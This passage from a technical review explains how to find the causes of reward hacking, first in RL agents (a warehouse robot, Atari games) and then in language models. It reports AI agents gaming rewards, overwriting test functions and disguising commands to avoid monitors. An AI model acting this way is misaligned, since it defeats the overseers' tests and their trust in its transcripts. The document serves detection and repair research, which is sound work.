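The designers write a corrected reward that gives the pickup bonus only the first time the robot lifts each parcel, then apply it to their recordings. The robot lifted one parcel 90 times, so the correction removes 89 bonuses, or 178 points. The episode scores −8 instead of 170, which means the repeated bonuses account for the whole excess.

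The designers should also rescore the scripted policy, whose six deliveries should still earn 62. If they had deleted the pickup bonus instead of correcting it, the robot's score would have fallen to −10, which looks just as convincing. But the script's score would also have fallen, to 50, because deleting the bonus takes points away from legitimate deliveries too.

Rescoring doesn't show what a policy would learn under the corrected reward. It also fails when the correction would have changed the episode. In the Qbert bug, for example, the game stays on the first level while the score climbs. A repaired game would have moved to the next level, so the rest of the recording could not have happened. The warehouse example avoids this problem because the flag affects only the score, so correcting it would not have changed how the robot and the parcel moved.

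The corrected score is −8 whether the flag fails only at bay 3 or at every bay. A short script can show which is true by lifting a parcel, putting it back and lifting it again at each bay. In this example, the second lift earns a bonus only at bay 3, so the designers can identify both the reward term and the environment feature responsible.

### Running the frozen policy in an edited environment

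The designers still don't know what the robot responds to. They can find out by freezing the policy, so that it stops learning, and running it in an edited warehouse. They could repair the flag without this test, but the test helps them predict what the policy will do if the layout changes.

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of why changing the environment is necessary. Two agents had to collect a pill from one end of a T-shaped maze. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor matched the pill's side, while agent B trained with every combination. In mazes like those A trained in, both agents found the pill about 99% of the time. When the experimenters chose the pill's side independently of the floor, B still found it 99.6% of the time, but A found it only about half the time because it had been using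 the floor to choose a side.

Suppose bay 5 in the warehouse is also 20 steps from the start. The designers can move the fault to bay 5, swap the markers of bays 3 and 5, or do both. The table shows the return for three things the policy might be following.

| Edit | Position of bay 3 | Marker of bay 3 | Some visible sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 170 | 170 | 170 |
| Fault moved to bay 5 | −8 | −8 | 170 |
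| Markers swapped | 170 | −8 | 170 |
| Both | −8 | 170 | 170 |

Moving the fault shows whether the robot follows it, but not whether the robot relies on the marker or the position. Swapping the markers distinguishes between those two. If the robot goes to bay 3 after every edit, it has learned the position. This result describes the trained policy and doesn't show that the reward is now sound. A return of −8 with the fault at bay 5 means only that this robot doesn't look for the fault there.

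### Moved coins and yellow gems

Langosco and colleagues made two changes to CoinRun. They first moved the coin away from the end of the level, to distinguish going for the coin from going to the end. They then let the agent pass through the end wall, to distinguish heading for the wall from simply moving right. The agent seems to have learned to move right.

The experimenters also changed the supply of keys in another game, where agents earned reward only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them all was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agents still went out of their way to collect every one before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

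These are all cases of goal misgeneralization, not exploits, so the experiments are a guide to finding which feature a policy follows, but not which flaw in the reward it exploits.

A test in an edited environment also needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, just by running into it. The agent's success rate alone is therefore not good evidence that it usually pursued the coin, and its small advantage over the script could have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

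Even a well-designed edit can change more than the experimenters intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring the familiar colour to the familiar shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found other differences between the two objects. Shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the original line.

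They redrew the objects to remove these differences and used small mazes without dead ends, so that an agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. The first agent they trained still preferred the gem, so they trained over 1,000 more to find out why.

The proposed explanation depends on how a computer stores colour. Each picture has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using the green channel alone. A red line on a black background is invisible in that channel, so the agent goes for the yellow gem, the only object it can detect.

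To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 agents a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly between the two. Their preference for green over red accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. This is good evidence that the colour channel matters, but it leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which is inconsistent with relying on a single channel.

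The warehouse designers could make a similar mistake when they swap the markers. If bay 3's marker is red and bay 5's is blue, a robot that follows the swap may be responding to the colour red rather than to the number painted on the marker. The designers could test this by painting both markers the same colour before swapping them.

### Removing or capping the term and retraining

The third test changes the reward and trains a new policy. *IR³* (2026), a paper on language models, lists several ways to do this once a team has identified the exploited part of a reward. The team can drop that part, subtract it as a penalty, or set a limit on it and automatically increase a penalty whenever the policy exceeds the limit.

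If the warehouse designers drop the pickup bonus, the loop earns −10 and eight deliveries earn 70. If they instead cap pickup points at 16 per episode, the loop earns 6 and eight deliveries still earn 86. If a robot newly trained under either change makes deliveries, that would show that the exploit depended on a large total of pickup points. It wouldn't show whether the designers should change the bonus or fix the flag, since both changes work without altering the flag.

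If the robot fails to make deliveries, the result is harder to interpret, because without the pickup bonus it may never have made a first delivery to learn from. The designers could wrongly conclude that something else in the reward discourages deliveries.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report that punching monkeys in the Atari game Kangaroo earns 4.5 times as much as the intended goal of reaching the joey. When they removed the monkeys and falling coconuts in *HackAtari*, their set of edited Atari games, the trained agents' average score fell from 1,838 to 0. Agents trained from scratch on the edited game also scored 0, although people found it much easier than the original. They then started agents on a randomly chosen floor, sometimes close to the joey, and these agents learned to reach it. The earlier agents had never got far enough to discover that reaching the joey earned reward.

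The cap avoids this problem because it leaves the early bonuses in place. This makes it a better test than removal when the suspected term also helps the robot learn.

### Repairing the environment and retraining

The most resource-intensive test is to fix the flag at bay 3, leave the reward as the designers wrote it, and train a new robot. If the flag was the only serious problem, the new robot should make deliveries and earn about 86, with about eight parcels at the dock.

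A higher return can be legitimate. If the robot earns 110 and there are ten parcels at the dock, the designers underestimated the robot, since 10 × 12 − 10 = 110. An excess that the parcel count can't explain means there is a second loophole. For example, the robot might make one delivery in 25 steps, then spend the rest of the episode repeatedly lifting that parcel off the dock and unloading it again. If the code counts each unloading as a delivery, the robot earns 872 with only one parcel at the dock. The robot may not have found this loophole in the first training run because it had already settled into its loop at bay 3.

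A return of 86 shows that the repaired environment supports the intended behaviour, at least for this learner and this amount of training. It doesn't prove that no loopholes remain. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, provide some evidence on how long a repair lasts. They repaired flawed rewards for traffic control, pandemic response, insulin dosing and a small grid world, mostly the same tasks that Pan and colleagues had used. Their method adds a learned correction g to the draft reward:

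r_repaired(s, a, s′) = r_draft(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, collects preferences between its trajectories and those of a reference policy, and fits g to all the preferences collected so far. The experiments used preferences simulated with the true reward instead of human preferences.

Many corrections could match the same preferences. Suppose someone prefers the warehouse script, which earns 62, to the loop, which earns 170. The program could add more than 108 points to the script's trajectory or subtract more than 108 from the loop's. Adding points to the script would leave the loop's reward unchanged, so a robot could still use the loop in spare moments. The method therefore penalizes changes to the preferred trajectory, so the program tends to lower the reward for the other one. Subtracting 2 points for each repeated pickup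 would reduce the loop's reward to −8.

The repaired rewards also worked when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used them to train new policies with different random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. Training for longer gave the same or better results on the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance on the insulin task eventually got worse. A second loophole would produce this decline, though they did not identify the cause. The warehouse designers should continue training well past the point where the return first reaches 86.

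### Super Mario bugs repaired by non-experts

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people without expertise in reinforcement learning could repair an agent. They gave 13 people a bot that played a clone of Super Mario Bros., on a level designed to make it fail in three places:

- It ran into enemies when there were coins above it.
- It tried to stomp on an enemy, hit a platform overhead and died.
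- It jumped in circles forever when it faced an enemy trapped beside a pipe.

Users could pause the game and ask why the bot had chosen an action, or why it hadn't chosen another. The answer included the danger, the bot's next goal, the likely results of the alternative and two features of the situation. The goal given was the reward term that had earned the most in a two-second simulation. Users corrected the bot by editing the same kind of explanation, selecting a better action, a better goal and the features that mattered. The system then practised in a small training environment matching that description and updated the policy for similar situations, usually within 30 seconds.

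Twelve of the 13 users got the bot to finish the level, and eight made every change they wanted. Repairing the three bugs took about 25 minutes on average. But there was no comparison group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much the explanations helped, and the quick retraining may account for most of the success.

To investigate what caused the bot's three bugs, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi trained eight new bots with adjusted rewards, which took between three and seven hours. Two still had all three bugs, and the other six had only the first. They concluded that the first bug probably came from the bot's transition model, its learned predictions of what happens after each action, and that the other two came from the reward.

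Fixing a bug by changing the reward doesn't prove that the old reward caused it, because a new reward can compensate for a fault elsewhere. The failure of one set of adjustments also doesn't rule out the reward as the cause of the first bug. The original bot had also trained on a different level, so it may have failed just because the situations were new. Training more bots with the old reward would have shown how often the bugs disappeared by themselves, but the researchers describe no such comparison. They acknowledge that they need a better way to identify the causes.

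### How a test can confirm the wrong cause

An easy mistake is to change several things at once. If the warehouse designers had moved both the fault and the marker to bay 5, and the robot had followed, they might have concluded that it could detect the fault. But a robot that only recognized the marker would also have gone to bay 5. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recommend changing one component of the simulator's state at a time.

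A single change to the environment can put the policy in a situation it could never have met in training. Witty and colleagues studied agents playing Amidar, which rewards the player for walking along each segment of a track for the first time. In one example, they marked one segment as walked before the game began. The agent started closer to finishing the level but earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. After edits like this, agents often stood still.

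If the warehouse robot stops moving when the designers swap two markers, it may be confused by the change rather than unable to find its target. A useful control is to swap two markers that should not matter, such as those of bays 1 and 2. If the robot stops then as well, the first result is weak evidence about bay 3. The designers should also record how efficiently the robot moves. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, a trained agent reached an object in about four steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent acting at random, so the researchers could tell a real preference from wandering.

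Another control is to train new agents in the edited environment. Witty and colleagues found that agents trained with some segments already filled earned 77% of the normal reward, so that edit had not made the game much harder. Agents trained with some enemies removed earned only 14%, so a low score after that edit would be poor evidence against the original policy.

The Pong agents described earlier were tested this way. In one *HackAtari* version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. The original agents' average score fell from 16.0 to −12.6, while agents trained on the edited game scored 18.1. Since the game was still winnable and the opponent was still on screen, the drop makes it more likely that the original agents had depended on the opponent's movements.

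Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, suggest testing agents on edited games that people find no harder than the originals. In their study, human scores rose on 13 of 15 edited games, while most trained agents did much worse. They concluded that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts, which is a little too strong, because a network may fail in an easy but unfamiliar game without relying on any particular shortcut. Still, testing an edit on people is a sensible way to check that it hasn't made the task harder.

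Retraining introduces another source of error, because changing only the random seed can produce a different policy. In the study of colours and shapes, a new seed alone could reverse an agent's preference. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. So if a single retrained warehouse robot makes deliveries, it might have avoided the loop by luck.

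The designers should train several robots with the repair and several without it. Suppose all five unrepaired robots learn the loop and none of the five repaired ones do. If the repair had no effect, this split would have a probability of 1 in 252. With three robots in each group, it would be 1 in 20. Avoiding the loop in five runs still doesn't rule out a rare failure, since a loop that appears in 10% of runs would be absent from all five about 59% of the time.

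Finally, a patch can remove the symptom and leave the cause in place. The cap on pickup points makes the loop unattractive, but a robot that manages only six deliveries could still collect two extra bonuses at bay 3 and earn 66 instead of 62. The Super Mario repairs have a similar weakness. They change the policy in situations that match the user's description but leave the original reward unchanged, so the same bug could appear in a situation the user didn't describe.

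The designers can check whether they have fixed the fault itself by removing any cap or ban and running the original looping policy again. If the flag works, the policy will score −8. If it scores 170, the fault is still there, even if every newly trained robot is making deliveries. The designers should keep the old policy and repeat this check whenever someone changes the scoring code.

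## Applying the steps to language models

A team training a language model can face the same puzzle as the warehouse designers, but with different material to inspect. The policy is the model, and a trajectory is the text it writes or a transcript of its tool calls and their results. The reward often comes from a test suite or a second model acting as a judge, so it may be a single score with no named terms. There may also be no critic, since GRPO, a common training method, compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt and doesn't need a value function.

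Each step of the diagnosis still has a rough counterpart.

| Step | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| Confirm the anomaly | Compare the training score with a stricter checker's |
| Split the return by term | Log each rubric item, or trace the judge's score to internal features |
| Watch trajectories | Read transcripts, often with another model's help |
| Read the value function | Follow signals in the model's internal activity as it writes |
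| Select critical states | Group similar actions and read examples from each group |
| Map saliency | Compare answers that differ in one surface feature |
| Test by intervention | Edit an answer and rescore it, or close the loophole and retrain |

For the first step, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tracks the difference between the rewards given by a secure and an insecure checker. If the gap grows, the model is earning reward that the secure checker would not give, much as the warehouse robot earned points without delivering parcels.

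*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes the closest equivalent to a plot of the value function. Its classifiers use the model's internal activity to score every token (a word or part of a word). Signs of an exploit often appeared in this activity before they appeared in the final output. But the score measures resemblance to known exploits rather than expected reward, and the experiments used only one benchmark.

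Grouping actions takes care because transcripts about the same software tend to look alike whatever the model is doing. *Hodoscope* (2026) first summarizes each action by its general purpose, so that searches for a function in two different codebases are grouped together. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes single transcripts, then batches, then the whole run, to find which behaviours grew stronger during training.

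### Reading transcripts

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected 103 transcripts in which models tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints without being prompted to. It found them through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of anomalous scores. A training run produces far more text than people can read, and *SearchArt* (2026), a paper on training a search agent, argues that behaviour changes too much during training for fixed rules to cover every exploit. Many teams therefore use language models to read the output.

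*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six such readers on 5,021 answers and transcripts. The best one would rank a random exploit above a random honest answer 96% of the time. However, the four strongest readers with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long tool-use transcripts than on the other material. Those collections also differ in subject and labelling, so length may not be the reason. One reader's ranking score fell from 97.7% to 64.5% when it was shown only the model's reasoning. The readers only had to decide whether an exploit was present, so the test did not measure whether they could name its cause.

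*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tested whether readers could name the type of exploit in a coding transcript. Claude wrote the 517 transcripts to include or avoid particular exploits, and software engineers checked them, so the right answers were known. GPT-5.2 scored highest on detection, with 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. The score penalizes both missed exploits and false alarms.

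Readers were fairly good at naming exploits that tampered with tests, scoring about 0.6 to 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 on exploits that depended on context, such as using leaked information. They also tended to excuse an exploit when the user in the transcript had accepted the work. Even when a reader names the correct type, such as "test modification", the team still has to find which file or permission made the exploit possible.

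Reading transcripts can also suggest that a policy is skilled. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) investigates why one source of training tasks worked better than the rest. The researchers compared statistics from about 11,000 training transcripts with those from a baseline, and had GPT-5 judge 30 pairs of transcripts from before and after training. They concluded that the model had learned legitimate exploration. Because nobody knew the correct explanation in advance, the case illustrates the procedure but doesn't test its accuracy.

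A transcript may not accurately record what happened. In an incident report, METR (2026) found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### A judge with a planted bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted exploits so that they would know both the cause and roughly when each one began. In their training environment, CHERRL, one judge scores answers against a written rubric, and a second adds a bonus for an irrelevant habit:

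biased reward = clean reward + α · b

Here b is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the size of the bonus, which is 0.5 in the main experiments. An answer with a clean score of 0.6 that praises itself earns 1.1, more than a better answer that scores 0.9 and gets no bonus. The model trains on the total, but the experimenters record the clean score and the bonus separately, as the warehouse designers did with their reward terms.

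Qwen3-4B, a small model, was trained to follow instructions or answer medical questions, with a bonus for particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and bonus. In the other two, the rewarded behavior was probably too rare in that kind of answer for the model to discover it during the run. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made one exploit start at step 70 instead of step 133, which is good evidence that the bonus caused it.

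Exploits usually spread gradually, so the experimenters needed a rule for when one had begun. They used two measures:

- the average gap between the biased and clean rewards. With α at 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earned the bonus.
- the share of top-scoring answers that showed the habit, according to a text search.

The onset is the first step at which both measures, smoothed over five steps, pass their thresholds. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds, took the most common result as the reference onset, and reported the earliest and latest results as a range.

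*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the onset of a bias also varies substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs, so the onset measured in one run should not be taken as a fixed property of the bias.

### Bracketing the onset and narrowing it

Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model with tools for reading checkpoints and running code. It received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward or the bonus. In successful cases, it worked as follows:

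1. It sampled early, middle and late checkpoints and looked for a habit that had become common.
2. It counted how often the habit appeared at widely spaced checkpoints.
3. It found two checkpoints between which the habit became much more common.
4. It checked the steps between them closely and reported an onset with evidence.

If a habit only ever became more common, halving the interval each time would narrow 630 steps to one in ten checks.

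The method worked in three recorded cases. In the first, the agent noticed that medical answers increasingly ended with a "feel free" phrase and placed the onset at step 91, matching the reference. In the second, it tracked words related to "empower" and chose step 115, one step before the reference. The third case involved self-praise, which was harder to count, so the agent relied more on reading answers and chose step 480, two steps after the reference.

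In the boundary case, an agent built on a different model mainly compared the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the exploit but put the onset at the last checkpoint, step 631, while the reference onset was step 116. The last checkpoint could show that the habit was established, but not when it began. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints also mixes the exploit with everything else the model learned in between. In the warehouse, this comparison would show an untrained robot and a looping one, but would miss that the robot was making deliveries halfway through training.

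These cases, which Wang and colleagues chose as illustrations, aren't typical. The version of the agent that chose step 115 in the second case averaged 157 over repeated attempts. The table shows the best version's average estimates.

| Task and planted bias | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Agent's name for the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | Commentary on its own answer |
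| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | Wordiness and "empower" |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | Format template |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Inflated length |
| Medical, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Padding with commentary |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Self-praise |

Five estimates were within 16 steps of the reference, and the sixth fell inside a wide range. The total error was 120 steps, compared with 198 when the same language model worked as a general coding agent without the specialized tools. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed checkpoints, missed three exploits.

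The agent was less reliable at naming the exploit. Its answers matched the planted bias in both self-praise runs and the format run. In the medical run where the bias was toward particular words, it blamed length, even though it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. Another version of the agent dated the medical self-praise to within one step but called it a format template. Wang and colleagues did not score the names. The results also don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm, because all six test runs contained an exploit.

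### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Sometimes an investigator has the model from before and after training but no access to the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward from how the model's answers changed. They assume that training made high-reward answers more likely while keeping the model close to its earlier version. The reward for answer y to prompt x is then

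R(x, y) = β log[π_after(y | x) / π_before(y | x)] + a constant for that prompt

where π is the probability of the answer and β sets how strongly training held the model back. With β at 1, an answer that became ten times as likely has a reward 2.3 points higher than one whose probability stayed the same.

A network learns to pick the newer model's answer out of five, with the other four coming from the older model. The network's score serves as the recovered reward. In tests with five known reward models, the recovered and original rewards ranked answers similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. These results support the first stage of the method but don't test whether the method can find an exploit.

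The second stage splits the score with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The score becomes a weighted sum of these features, similar to a log of additive reward terms, except that the features are not yet labeled. A team that controls the reward model could instead build this decomposition into it from the start, as *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) proposes.

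To find the exploited features, Beigi and colleagues compare each feature's contribution on known exploits with its usual contribution:

H = (average on exploited examples − usual average) / usual standard deviation

The method flags a feature if it adds to the reward on exploited examples and its H is above 2. Suppose a feature usually adds 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.05, but adds 0.25 on exploited examples. Its H is (0.25 − 0.10) / 0.05 = 3, so the method flags it. Because H is based on an average over the exploited examples, it can miss a feature that only some exploits use. If the feature's contribution rises by five standard deviations on a fifth of the examples and stays the same on the rest, H is only 1 and the method doesn't flag it.

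The method flagged 22 features for a bias towards long answers, which fell into four groups (elaboration, restatement, caveats and list padding). For excessive refusals, it flagged 19 features related to refusal templates, hedging and safety phrases. Across three kinds of exploit, the flagged features' combined contribution ranked exploited answers above honest ones 86% to 91% of the time. For the length bias, a simple measure of length did so 79% of the time. The abstract also reports a precision above 90%, but the results tables don't include that figure.

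The feature names are specific, but much of the information in them came from the experimenters. The method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, and GPT-4o named each feature from passages in those examples. Features selected using long-winded answers are therefore likely to get names about long-windedness. The 22 features also can't be checked against a list of correct ones, because the experimenters did not plant the individual features.

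Retraining gives better evidence that the features matter. When Beigi and colleagues penalized the flagged features, the refusal rate fell from 23.4% to 8.2% on harmless requests and rose from 89.8% to 91.2% on harmful ones. They don't report penalizing the same number of randomly chosen features for comparison.

A feature that separates high-reward from low-reward answers may have a mundane explanation. Nagilla, Manta and Jameson (2026) found in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* that such features mostly tracked whether a solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of high-reward solutions and 69% of low-reward ones. They applied their autoencoder to a language model's activity rather than to a recovered reward, but checking for the effect of completeness would also be worthwhile for IR³.

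### Exploits that score as well as good answers

A reward model can contain information about an exploit that its score doesn't reveal. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average rewards were 0.91 and 0.89, which is unsurprising because the comparison included only high-reward answers. But a classifier that read the reward model's internal activity rated the genuine answers 89% likely to be genuine on average, and the exploits 21%.

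The two groups also separated along an internal direction that runs from answers people rejected to answers they preferred. This is useful for detection, but the classifier gives only a probability and doesn't identify the feature that earned the reward. The experimenters had not planted a bias in the reward model, so they had no known cause to check an explanation against. The genuine answers also came from the same pool as the classifier's training examples, so its results may look better than they would on new material.

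### Testing the suspected feature

Editing an answer is a quick way to test a suspected cause. If an investigator deletes the self-praise from an answer in CHERRL and leaves the rest unchanged, the biased reward should fall by about 0.5. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a similar idea inside a reward model. It creates pairs of answers that differ in format or style, finds the internal features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them when the model scores answers.

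The slower test is to close the loophole and retrain. In *Steering RL Training*, a coding model can earn reward by overwriting the function that runs its tests. The researchers compare it with a model trained without that loophole. This shows what the loophole adds, but they could make the comparison only because they already knew which function to protect.

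## How well each technique locates the cause

The warehouse designers used several techniques in sequence, so their success doesn't show which ones a team could skip. A few studies compare techniques on the same agents, or compare people who saw an explanation with people who saw none. The studies of game-playing and driving agents below gave people related tasks, such as working out an agent's priorities or spotting a faulty agent. They are indirect evidence about locating the cause, because they did not plant an exploit in the reward and ask people to find its cause.

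### Reward bars and highlight clips

Septon, Huber and colleagues tested two of the techniques together in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained some agents to drive on a simulated motorway, with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and others to play Ms. Pac-Man, with different weights on pills, power pills and ghosts. Participants compared two reward terms at a time and said which one the agent prioritised, or that it prioritised neither.

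Each participant saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random. Half the groups watched short videos, and the other half saw still pictures with bars for the component values. After screening, 127 participants remained for the motorway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

The bars improved people's answers on the motorway (p < 0.02 for every comparison) and in Ms. Pac-Man (p < 0.001 for every comparison), regardless of how the program chose the states. HIGHLIGHTS videos led to better answers than random videos in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. When people had the bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall.

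The technique seemed to help more when an agent's two priorities were close. For example, one motorway agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes, and one Ms. Pac-Man agent valued ghosts only slightly more than pills. The table shows how often people ranked each agent's two priorities correctly.

| Agent and presentation | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS states |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway, video | 18% | 26% |
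| Motorway, picture with bars | 44% | 55% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, video | 12% | 30% |
| Ms. Pac-Man, picture with bars | 20% | 31% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would score 33%, so the Ms. Pac-Man figures are not evidence of success. On the motorway, the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups with bars overlap widely (34% to 54% and 41% to 69%), so the extra benefit of HIGHLIGHTS is plausible but uncertain.

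Septon and colleagues suggest that their task may have suited reward bars too well, since the bars nearly give the answer. A further problem in Ms. Pac-Man is that the researchers worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. The agents also learned with the hybrid reward architecture, whose component values assume a different policy for each reward term.

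The Ms. Pac-Man agents show why designers can't infer an agent's priorities from the reward code. Without special weights, the agent gave the highest priority to ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, even though each was worth the least. The warehouse robot similarly prefers a 2-point bonus to a 10-point one because it can collect the smaller bonus every second step.

### What the agent would have done otherwise

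Reward bars show the reward an agent expects from an action but not what would happen next. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, therefore show two videos side by side. One shows what the agent actually did, and the other shows what happens when it takes its second-best action and then follows its policy for seven steps.

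They tested this with three motorway agents of the same kind. In one experiment, 115 people each saw one type of explanation. In another, 49 people saw three types. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | One type per person | All three types |
|---|---|---|
| Video summary only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Alternative outcomes | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
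| Alternative outcomes and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than either explanation alone in both experiments. People in the second experiment always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but practice can't explain the first experiment's result. Anderson and colleagues had also found that combining two explanations worked when neither clearly worked alone, although they paired reward bars with saliency maps.

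It is less clear whether either explanation was useful alone. Amitai and colleagues describe both scores as better than random, but they also describe each question as a choice between two reward terms, so guessing would score 0.50. If the survey offered "indifferent" as a third answer, guessing would score 0.33.

In the warehouse, the method would fail at bay 3. The robot's second-best action there is to stand still for a step, after which it resumes the loop, so the two videos would show the same shuffling one step apart. Amitai and colleagues saw something similar when they chose states by the gap in Q-values. The cars returned to their original path almost at once. They suggest forcing several actions in a row instead of one.

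Comparing the loop with a delivery would work better here. Suppose the designers force the robot to carry its parcel to the dock and walk back, which takes about 40 steps. The trip earns 10 − 2 = 8 points, while the loop earns 38 in the same time. Playing videos of the trip and the loop next to their reward terms would show how much reward the robot gives up by delivering a parcel.

### Naming the reward an agent learned from

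Identifying an agent's whole reward is harder. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards. One earned a point for each dot, and another earned points for energy pills and ghosts. The third earned half a point for every step it survived. The fourth lost half a point for every step, so it learned to die quickly.

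One hundred people recruited online answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. In each question, they saw a game position with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and chose which of four goals the agent was pursuing. They also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it had helped them understand the agent.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating for understanding |
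|---|---|---|
| Video from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Written description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Only the training videos clearly beat this for every goal, and even their scores ranged from 40.5% for the dot-eating agent to 69.3% for the ghost-hunting agent.

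The forecast of future rewards uses the temporal reward decomposition described earlier. People scored 50.5% with it on the agent whose goal was to die, but only about 30% on average on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by the minus sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to compare the size and timing of the rewards.

The written descriptions scored 46.5% on the agent that tried to survive, partly because people often guessed "survive". They chose it for 144 of the 400 questions with these descriptions, although it was correct for only 100.

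Saliency maps misled people. For all four agents, the most common answer was wrong. People most often mistook the agent whose goal was to die for the one whose goal was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the picture people think matter for a goal differ from the parts the network uses. This fits the tests by Atrey and colleagues, in which plausible explanations of bright patches turned out to be wrong.

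The results favour watching the agent, but they don't show why the videos worked. No group watched an ordinary recording, which might have done just as well as a video selected from training. Towers also helped develop the two methods that came first and second. The participants were not specialists, and some wrote that the survey or the explanations confused them. A designer who knows the reward function would find a forecast of 2 points every second step much easier to interpret than they did.

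Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy when they used the saliency maps or the written descriptions. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those 188 were right. With the written descriptions, 21% of "very confident" answers were right. With the training videos, however, confidence rose with accuracy, and 60% of "very confident" answers were right.

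People's ratings of explanations can mislead developers too. People thought the written descriptions had helped them almost as much as the videos, despite scoring little better than chance. In the motorway study by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of 49 participants ranked the combined explanation last, although it led to the best answers. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should therefore measure what people can do with an explanation as well as what they think of it.

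### Spotting a faulty agent

Naming an agent's priorities is closer to finding a reward term than to finding an environment feature. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) came closest to studying the second task in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders about equally well, but hid the player's ship from one. They then asked people which agent was faulty and which of four objects it couldn't see (the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers).

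The explanations were edited pictures called counterfactual states. A generative network changes a frame from the game just enough that the agent would choose a different action. If removing an alien makes the agent move right instead of left, that alien probably affected its choice. In the edited pictures for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, which suggested that the ship's position didn't affect the agent's decisions.

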